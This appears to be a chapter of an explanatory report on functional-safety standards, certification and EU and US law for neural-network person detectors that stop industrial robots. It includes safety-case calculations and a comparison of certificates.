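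A note in both the draft and the current edition, which is published by BSI, the British standards body, states that sensors used in public may have to detect equipment such as wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. The designer still has to decide whether such detection is necessary. A scanner that reliably detects 40-millimetre objects would probably detect a wheelchair but might miss a thin walking stick. Whether a network would detect either one depends on its training images and labels.

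The draft also has an annex on children's heights, chest depths and head sizes. ISO 10218 assumes working adults, so a sensor that meets its requirements may be unsuitable for a metro station.

Certifiers already use the specification for engineered sensing. In *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use*, TÜV Rheinland announced that it had certified SICK's outdoorScan3, a laser scanner meant to work in fog, rain and snow. The Leuze radar has performance class D under the specification, along with PL d and SIL 2. Neither certificate concerns learned detection.

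### Sorting AI by what it does

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by its use and by how well engineers can show that it is safe. The usage levels run from A1 to D and are listed below with examples from a robot cell.

| Level | Use of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in a safety-related system | A network cancels the scanner's stop when it reports no person |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making its decisions | A network checks whether a camera lens is dirty |
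| B1, B2 | Helps only to develop the system | A network generates test images |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the arm early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function | A network counts carts on a separate computer |

These levels largely match the earlier distinction between cancelling stops and adding them. A detector that can only add stops fits level C, provided the risk is already acceptable without it. A detector that can cancel stops belongs at level A1, even if its maker describes it as an assistant to the scanner.

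The technology classes are more controversial. In class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In class II they can't do so fully, but they can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III no such methods are known. The Bureau of Indian Standards text puts deep learning models "more likely" in class II or class III, but leaves open the most important question, which of the two applies. An assessor can look for suitable requirements at every usage level if a person detector is in class II, but there are none for levels A1 to C if it is in class III, so the network has to stay at level D.

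At every level except D, the network must finish learning before it goes into use. A detector that keeps adjusting its weights on the factory floor therefore can't be part of a safety function under this scheme, even if the adjustments improve it.

The document is not binding. Nemko, a Norwegian certifier, describes it as guidance and a foundation for later standards. Developers use it, sometimes to show that their AI needs no safety approval. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) presents a network that helps operators judge where leaking gas will spread. Its developers kept it independent of the safety function, so it needs no safety back-up. This design is sensible for gas warnings, but a factory that wants its robot to ignore carts has to include the detector in the safety function.

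### IEC 61508 and its missing companion

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The draft third edition adopts the technology classes. According to BSI's page on Part 1, the standard will apply to class I on its own and to class II together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft excludes class III software but allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

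A supplier could therefore correctly advertise "SIL 2 hardware" for a computer running a network that misses a quarter of the people in front of it. The grade would cover faults in the processor and memory, but the network would miss those people even with the hardware working perfectly. The same draft points out that the standard does not give a final SIL to part of a safety function. An integrator still has to assess the whole chain from camera to brakes.

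The scope of the draft software part, also on BSI's site, lists classes I, II and III together without the condition about TS 22440. The sentence seems incomplete, so it would be unwise to read it as permission to use class III.

The final vote on the first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to the standards database Genorma. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. Genorma's summary describes the AI change as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance, so the detailed requirements will have to come from TS 22440.

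TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, a joint group of AI specialists and functional safety engineers is writing them. The first part will set requirements for AI within safety functions, conventional safeguards around AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. DIN notes that engineers are to use this part alongside existing safety standards.

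Genorma dates the first part's registration to May 2024. The comment period for the third part's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, the hydrogen paper still described TS 22440 as a committee draft. So if IEC 61508 is published on schedule, the only document through which it covers class II may still be unfinished.

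### What factories borrowed from cars

Carmakers needed rules for learned perception before robot makers did, and they now have three documents that each cover part of the problem. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how the three fit together.

| Possible cause | Document |
|---|---|
| A camera chip has failed, or the braking code contains an error | ISO 26262, on functional safety |
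| Everything works as built, but low sun hides the pedestrian from the camera | ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies |
| The training images contained too few people with umbrellas | ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, together with the other two |

The middle row matters most for people who come from machine safety. Uber's software failure in Tempe was of this kind, and calculating component failure rates would not have revealed it in advance.

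ISO/PAS 8800 organizes the development of an AI system as a repeated cycle in which the team sets requirements, collects data, designs and trains the network, evaluates it, and reduces the risks found. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the sources of these requirements, including the safety tasks allocated to the AI, a definition of its possible inputs, and any insufficiencies that appear in operation. A near miss after installation can therefore start another round of development.

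Fraunhofer IKS applied this cycle to person detection in factories. A simple round might go like this:

1. The risk assessment identifies workers who kneel to pick up dropped parts. The team requires the system to detect them within three metres of the arm, in the hall's normal lighting.
2. The team records kneeling workers for training and different ones for testing.
3. It trains the network and finds that it misses 12 of the 300 kneeling workers in the test, all behind a low table.
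4. It adds a camera on the far side of the table and tests everything again, including the postures that caused no trouble before.

The best remedy here is a camera rather than more training, but the team can easily overlook this if it treats each miss as a problem with the network. The team also needs a target miss rate to know when to stop repeating the cycle. A factory target can be much harder to demonstrate than four rounds of steady improvement would suggest.

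In February 2026, ANSI (2026) listed proposals for two new parts of the automotive document, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

### Arguing that people in the cell are detected

Because no single test can show that a system is safe enough, engineers present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the arm stops before it can hit anyone", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. One of these would be that the system detects people in the cell. Others would cover the brakes, the separation distance and the restart procedure.

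The four criteria for test data in TR 5469 can serve as the main steps of the detection branch. The table below adds a fifth row because the evidence also has to apply to the installed machine.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous situation in the risk assessment has test data | A list linking each situation to recordings | Nobody thought of a worker lying under the conveyor |
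| The data cover the reasonable variations of each situation | Counts by posture, clothing, lighting and direction | All the kneeling workers are the same two people |
| The data are large and diverse enough | An upper limit on the miss rate | The limit is higher than the target |
| Similar inputs give stable results | Tests with small changes in position and brightness | The network misses a worker when the light dims slightly |
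| The results apply to the installed system | Software version, camera positions and records from use | The factory issues new uniforms |

The third claim is often the hardest. Suppose the system has to meet the limit for PL b, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the team allots a tenth of that to kneeling workers. People enter ten times an hour, and one in a thousand kneels. The highest acceptable miss rate for kneeling workers is then

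$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10 \times 10^{-3}} = 10^{-4}$$

By the rule of three, the team needs 30,000 independent entries by kneeling workers, all of them detected, to support the claim. Three hundred recordings would not be enough, even if the detector found everyone in them.

It could instead change the argument by adding a separate safeguard. If that safeguard stops the arm for 99% of the kneeling workers whom the network misses, the network's allowed miss rate rises to 1%, and 300 entries without a miss would be enough. That branch of the argument then needs evidence for the 99%, measured on people the network missed rather than on people in general.

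A written argument like this shows the weak point, which a single accuracy figure would not. It can't supply missing evidence, and the team that writes it wants the machine approved. An outside assessor should therefore spend most of their effort on the first row, because more data about kneeling workers won't reveal a situation missing from the list.

### Which learned detectors have certificates?

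Invanta, a Czech company, announced in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its NeuraSafe camera sensor had been certified to safety integrity level (SIL) 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. The sensor can stop a machine or prevent it from starting when a person is in a critical zone. The company calls it the first certified camera sensor of its kind. CPI Worldwide, a trade publisher, describes Invanta's system as a neural network that distinguishes people and body parts from material. NeuraSafe appears to be the only learned person detector with a publicly announced SIL.

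The Czech trade paper Technický týdeník attributes the certificate to "TÜV" without specifying which TÜV company issued it. The article describes a robot that slows when someone enters an orange zone and stops when they enter a red one, and it presents the sensor as a replacement for fences.

SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the same upper limit as PL b. Whether that is enough depends on the machine, so the paper's conclusion that a workplace guarded by the sensor is "truly safe" is too strong.

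Neither account gives a miss rate, the operating conditions or the method the certifier used to assess the network. If misses count towards the SIL 1 limit and people enter ten times an hour, the detector can miss at most one entry in a million. Showing this through operation alone would take the 300,000 failure-free hours calculated earlier. A small supplier could collect that many. Invanta had sold more than 70 units of an earlier product, and 70 sensors running nonstop would need about six months, provided they all used the same software and somebody checked for misses. Neither account mentions such a trial, so the certificate may be based mainly on the hardware and the development process.

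The German supplier LUIS had its EDGE AI camera warning system certified in March 2025 under test principles for construction and agricultural machines. BG BAU, the accident insurer for the German construction industry, carried out the tests. They cover assistance for a driver rather than an automatic stop, but testers directly check whether the system detects real people.

DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) describes the current version of the test, which is newer than the LUIS certificate. A test person stands in at least 20 positions in front of a stationary machine, with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. At the three closest positions, the person faces the sensor, turns sideways and turns away. At each of the other positions, the testers randomly choose two of six poses, three of which are kneeling. This makes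 at least 86 trials, and the system must give a warning in every one. The testers also run trials with about a third of the person's body hidden.

The testers also dress a cylinder in a high-visibility vest and place it in at least ten positions. The system fails if it reports the cylinder as a person. This test is a good check on whether the network has merely learned to recognise vests.

Passing all 86 trials gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3.4%, if the trials are independent and representative. A detector that misses 1% of people would have a 42% chance of passing. This evidence may be enough for a warning system, but it falls far short of what a safety integrity level requires. The test person is between 1.50 and 1.90 metres tall and wears everyday clothing, so the trials provide no evidence about small children or wheelchair users.

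The next table compares these certificates with others that a buyer could mistake for approval of learned detection.

| Certificate | Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Invanta NeuraSafe, from a TÜV company | SIL 1 | A learned person detector that slows or stops machines |
| LUIS EDGE AI, from BG BAU | No safety level announced | A learned person detector that assists drivers |
| Dongfeng's development centre, from TÜV Rheinland (2026) | ISO/PAS 8800 | The carmaker's management processes |
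| Pilz PSENvip, from TÜV SÜD | PL e, SIL 3 | A camera-based guard for press brakes |
| Sonair ADAR, from exida | PL d, SIL 2 | An ultrasonic sensor that detects objects by size |

TÜV Rheinland announced the Dongfeng certificate, its first under ISO/PAS 8800, in August 2026. The certificate is evidence that the Chinese carmaker organises its AI development properly, but not that any particular detector works. The Pilz guard uses a camera and has the highest grade in the table. But TÜV SÜD tested it under the part of IEC 61496 for light curtains and similar devices, so its grade is no precedent for a network that recognises people.

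### Can a network earn a high level?

Assessors who would refuse a high safety level to a network on its own can cite its missing specification, the number of failure-free hours required and the fact that its errors are systematic. They can also cite class III, because if nobody knows a method that reduces the risk enough, following a careful process doesn't create one. Fraunhofer IKS, which develops such detectors, writes that technical and legislative challenges still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical environments. Invanta's certificate is an exception, but only at the lowest safety integrity level.

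*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues for combining a structured safety case with runtime monitoring. Its proposed monitor, FAME, checks a network's behaviour against formally written rules and puts the system into a safe state when the network fails. Engineers can trace each safety goal to a rule and then to the monitor's decisions and logs, which restores some of the traceability lost in training. The paper presents this as a defensible route to certification for the most safety-critical uses in cars, including those at the strictest automotive safety level.

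The argument is convincing for failures that engineers can express as rules. A monitor could stop the arm when the image freezes, the camera goes dark or a tracked worker vanishes in the middle of the floor. The argument is much weaker for a worker the network never detected, because the monitor has no track to check. It would need a rule that recognises every person, which nobody can write, and if such a rule existed, the factory could use it to detect people instead of the network.

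Suppose a network misses one entry in 10,000 and people enter ten times an hour. That gives 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, so to meet the limit for PL d, the monitor has to stop the arm in all but one in a thousand of those misses. The monitoring that Thumm and colleagues tested in 2026 fell far short of this. Other monitors may do better, but a certifier should ask for test results on the network's actual misses.

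TR 5469 is compatible with both positions. It recommends a robust architecture over improving the AI alone, and suggests conventional back-ups, limits on what the AI can command, and redundant networks. If a monitor also uses AI, the designer has to justify treating it as independent of the network it monitors. With a conventional back-up that reliably detects people, the complete safety function could plausibly reach a high safety level, mostly because of the back-up.

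Until TS 22440 is finished, the outcome depends largely on the individual assessor. One could put a person detector in class II and accept it with extra tests and monitoring, while another could put it in class III and reject it. A buyer who sees only the resulting grade can't tell how the assessor chose the class, so the assessment report and the stated operating conditions are worth requesting along with the certificate.

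## What does the law require?

A certificate such as Invanta's shows that an assessor accepted a product under a technical standard. It does not settle whether a supplier may sell the product, or who is responsible if the product fails to detect someone. The European Union makes manufacturers show that a machine is safe before they sell it. American federal law mostly regulates the employer who uses the machine.

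### The EU Machinery Regulation

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the European Union's Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some summaries, including the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), still give 14 January. That was the date in the first printed text, but a correction issued five days later changed it, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software.

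The essential health and safety requirements in Annex III set goals and leave the engineering to the manufacturer. None of them limits how many people a detector may miss.

These goals are hard to apply to learned detection. If a component of a protective device fails, the moving parts have to stop or stay still. That covers a light curtain with a burnt-out lamp, but not a network that misses a crouching worker, because no component has failed. Another clause covers the miss by requiring that people cannot reach moving parts while the parts are moving. Taken literally, it would rule out any detector that ever misses anyone. But Annex III accepts that the state of the art may make some objectives impossible to meet, in which case the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. The manufacturer and any outside assessor have to decide whether a detector comes close enough.

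The rules on starting a machine address accidents like the palletising death described earlier, in which staff restart a robot without noticing that somebody is still in the danger zone. The operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the zone, or the control system must prevent a start while somebody is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal that gives people time to leave only if neither of these is applicable.

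Where people and machines share a space, the manufacturer must adapt the protection against dangerous contact to how they work together. The clause that requires this also covers the psychological stress of working with the machine. It specifies no distances or forces, so designers still take those from standards such as ISO 10218.

Stricter rules apply to machinery "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. When a learned model controls a robot, a limiter outside the model can keep the robot within its movement space. Keeping it to its defined task is harder, because a vision-language-action model accepts new instructions in ordinary language.

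Such a machine's control system must also record data on its software's safety decisions, and each record must be kept for a year. These records could show whether a detector missed someone before an accident, which existing injury reports almost never do. But the regulation requires them only so that a manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks, and it gives researchers and injured workers no right to see them.

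#### Who checks the product

Annex I determines whether a manufacturer can assess its own product.

| Where the product appears | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A | An independent assessor, called a notified body, always takes part |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer alone, if it follows suitable harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body takes part |
| Neither list | The manufacturer alone |

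Part A has six categories, two of which concern machine learning. One covers safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The other covers machinery with such systems built in. Part B includes all protective devices designed to detect people, such as light curtains and laser scanners.

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Following one is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to it in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Meeting an international standard or a safety integrity level does not by itself create this presumption.

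For Part B, the standards must be specific to the category of product and cover every relevant requirement. No such standard yet exists for learned detection. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), in April officials were close to finishing a review of about 670 existing standards. They planned to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

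### Does a frozen network evolve by itself?

Most person detectors stop learning before they are sold. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so manufacturers disagree about whether a network that was trained and then frozen belongs in Part A.

Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) reads the law broadly, arguing that it covers behaviour that came from learning, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would gain from this reading. It also does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

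The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, support the broad reading better. In recital 54, the European Union justifies outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave the category nearly empty, because safety engineers rarely let a detector change its own weights during use. Annex III forbids changes during a learning phase if they could be dangerous.

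The narrow reading starts from the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving". A frozen network changes only when a developer installs new weights. Part A also mentions machine learning separately, and if every trained network evolved by itself, the words "self-evolving" would add nothing. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, likewise treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as distinct properties. Annex III's description of the risk assessment also refers to hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests change after the sale.

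Both sides can cite recital 55. It exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network cannot learn during use, which favours the narrow reading, but nobody programmed it in the usual sense, which favours the broad one.

The narrow reading fits the wording better, while the broad one fits the stated reasons for the rule. How much the choice matters depends on how the detector reaches the factory.

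| Product | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Detector sold separately | Part A, so a notified body always takes part | Part B, so a notified body takes part until suitable harmonised standards exist |
| Detector that a robot maker builds into its own robot | Part A, for the detection system only | Neither list, so the maker assesses it alone |

A camera sold separately currently needs assessment by a notified body under both readings. The dispute matters far more in the second row, because Annex I does not list industrial robots. On the narrow reading, a robot maker could develop its own person detector, freeze it and sell the robot without any outside assessment. The same detector would need assessment by a notified body if another company sold it as a separate product. The reading also determines whether the rules on task limits and one-year records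 apply.

#### What the Commission's guide covers

The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation but has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first four draft chapters are dated 18 October 2026 and appeared the next day. The Commission's machinery expert group endorsed them on 5 November, and the Commission released them as a "Temporary and Partial Publication".

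One of these chapters is about control systems, but it covers only the log of software versions and protection against tampering and other outside influences. It does not cover the clauses on self-evolving machinery. A separate subgroup is writing about AI in safety functions, and in October the editorial group had not yet fully approved its draft. The complete guide was due by the end of 2026.

Even a clear answer in the guide would not be legally binding. At the April meeting, member states made the same point about a dispute over seat belts, warning that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide recommended. The Commission has the stronger option of amending Annex I. After consulting experts, it could add frozen person detectors to Part A by name if it found that they pose a serious risk and that suitable standards are lacking.

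### The July 2026 change

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its own duties for "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires outside assessment of the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, give a camera system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop as an example of a safety component. The draft also treats products in both parts of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I as meeting the outside-assessment condition, even where the manufacturer of a Part B product may assess it itself.

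A supplier cannot avoid the AI Act's definition of a safety component simply by calling its detector a productivity aid, because a component also counts if its failure endangers people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) lists false negatives among such failures and the blocking of a protective response among the dangers. A network that cancels a scanner's stops fits that description. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

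Until July 2026, the Machinery Regulation was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties would have applied directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B, where almost none of those duties apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by adopting delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council of member states can block. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and must reflect the AI Act's requirements on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

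#### The case for the move

Supporters want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. A single assessment could also improve safety. The danger from a detector's misses depends on the robot's stopping distance and how many people come near it, and an assessor of the whole machine has to consider all of these together.

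In its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), the British government concludes that relatively few machines are likely to meet the high-risk test for now, though it expects more to meet it in future. The government wrote the memorandum because the Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland.

#### The case against it

Critics can point to a gap of about eighteen months, from January 2027 to August 2028, when Annex III will not specifically require, for instance, that a detector's training data represent the people it has to protect. Manufacturers still have to assess the risks. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise them to use current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology, because they may be liable if they don't.

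This gap would exist even if machinery had not been moved to Section B, because the same law postponed the AI Act's own duties for AI in products to 2 August 2028.

The move matters more if the Commission misses its deadline. The duties would have started automatically under Section A, but under Section B they start only once the Commission has written them into delegated acts and neither Parliament nor the Council has objected. The content of those acts is also uncertain, and EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on it.

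Some duties may disappear, including the AI Act's requirement that employers inform workers before introducing a high-risk system. The Act's rules for organisations that use such systems are not on the list that the Commission has to carry over, and the Machinery Regulation is mainly about manufacturers. Other European laws require employers to provide safe equipment, but they were not written for learned detectors.

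### American duties on employers

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, does not approve robots or person detectors before they go on sale, and it has no standard specifically for robots. Instead, it holds employers to three general duties.

- **Guarding.** The employer must protect workers from hazards such as moving parts. The rule gives barriers and electronic safety devices as examples, so it does not insist on a fence.
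- **Lockout.** The employer must have a lockout procedure for servicing if an unexpected start could injure someone.
- **The general duty clause.** Where no specific rule applies, the employer must still remove recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

Under the lockout rule, a camera that holds a robot still does not count as lockout, however rarely it misses anyone, because it does not isolate the robot from its power source. The rule exempts minor, routine adjustments during production if the employer uses another effective form of protection. It also allows power to be restored for a test, but only after someone has checked that everyone is safely positioned or out of the area. That condition addresses the danger that killed the worker who was testing a sensor repair in 2018.

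American companies get technical detail from R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, so OSHA cannot penalise an employer merely for departing from it. But in a dispute under the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed, and a published industry standard is good evidence of both. Compliance helps an employer's defence but doesn't guarantee that OSHA will find the workplace safe.

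American law is more flexible than the European system because a factory can introduce a new safeguard without waiting for an assessor. Requiring outside approval can keep a safeguard out of use, as happened the one time OSHA made outside validation of presence sensors compulsory. In 1988, it allowed sensors to start the stroke of a mechanical power press once the operator's hands were clear, provided an independent organisation validated the system. No organisation offered to do so, and a 2004 review found that the technique had never been used. The drawback of the American approach is that a detector may be protecting people before anyone outside the companies involved has examined it.

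### One camera, two routes

Suppose a supplier wants to sell a camera in March 2027 that uses a frozen network to detect people and stop a robot arm.

In the EU, the sale would involve these steps:

1. The supplier classifies the camera as a safety component, because it sells the camera separately to protect people. It then assesses the risks, including foreseeable misuse, and documents how the camera meets Annex III.
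2. A notified body examines the design. This is compulsory on the broad reading of "self-evolving", and on the narrow reading because no suitable harmonised standard exists.
3. The supplier makes sure that every unit matches the approved design, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking with the notified body's number.
4. An integrator builds the camera into a robot cell and becomes the manufacturer of that cell. It must assess the whole installation, including the separation distance and the restart procedure, but the camera does not need a second outside assessment merely because it is now part of a machine.

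If the camera already had a certificate under the old directive, it would remain valid until its expiry date. According to the European Commission, the supplier might still need a supplementary certificate for the new AI requirements.

The law gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate, and there is no finished standard for AI in safety functions, so the notified body would have to judge the miss rate itself. It could reasonably ask for the miss rate per entry, the operating conditions, and test results for kneeling or partly hidden workers, but another notified body might ask for less.

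Suppose the factory later updates the network by retraining it on pictures of its new uniforms, and the new version misses more people who kneel. If the supplier had not planned for this, the factory may have made a "substantial modification", which would give it the legal duties of a manufacturer. But to meet that definition, the change must not only increase risk but also make new protective measures necessary, such as an added guard or sensor that requires changes to the safety control system. A factory that did not notice the extra misses would see no need for such measures, so it might never realise that it had to reassess the machine.

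In the United States, the supplier could sell the same camera without federal approval of its detection performance. A careful buyer would ask for a performance level and require the integrator to follow R15.06, but those obligations would come from the contract. The guarding rule, like Annex III, sets no maximum miss rate, so the employer would have to decide whether the camera protects workers well enough to comply. The employer would also have to keep its lockout procedure for repairs.

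An inspector might not examine the camera until someone is injured. Employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours and a severe injury within 24 hours. OSHA could then penalise the employer, but not the supplier just for making the camera. Workers' compensation usually replaces an injured worker's right to sue the employer. The worker could still sue the supplier, as Robert Williams's family sued the maker of the robot that killed him. To prove that the camera missed someone, the worker would need a record of its output, but no federal machine safety rule requires the camera to keep one.
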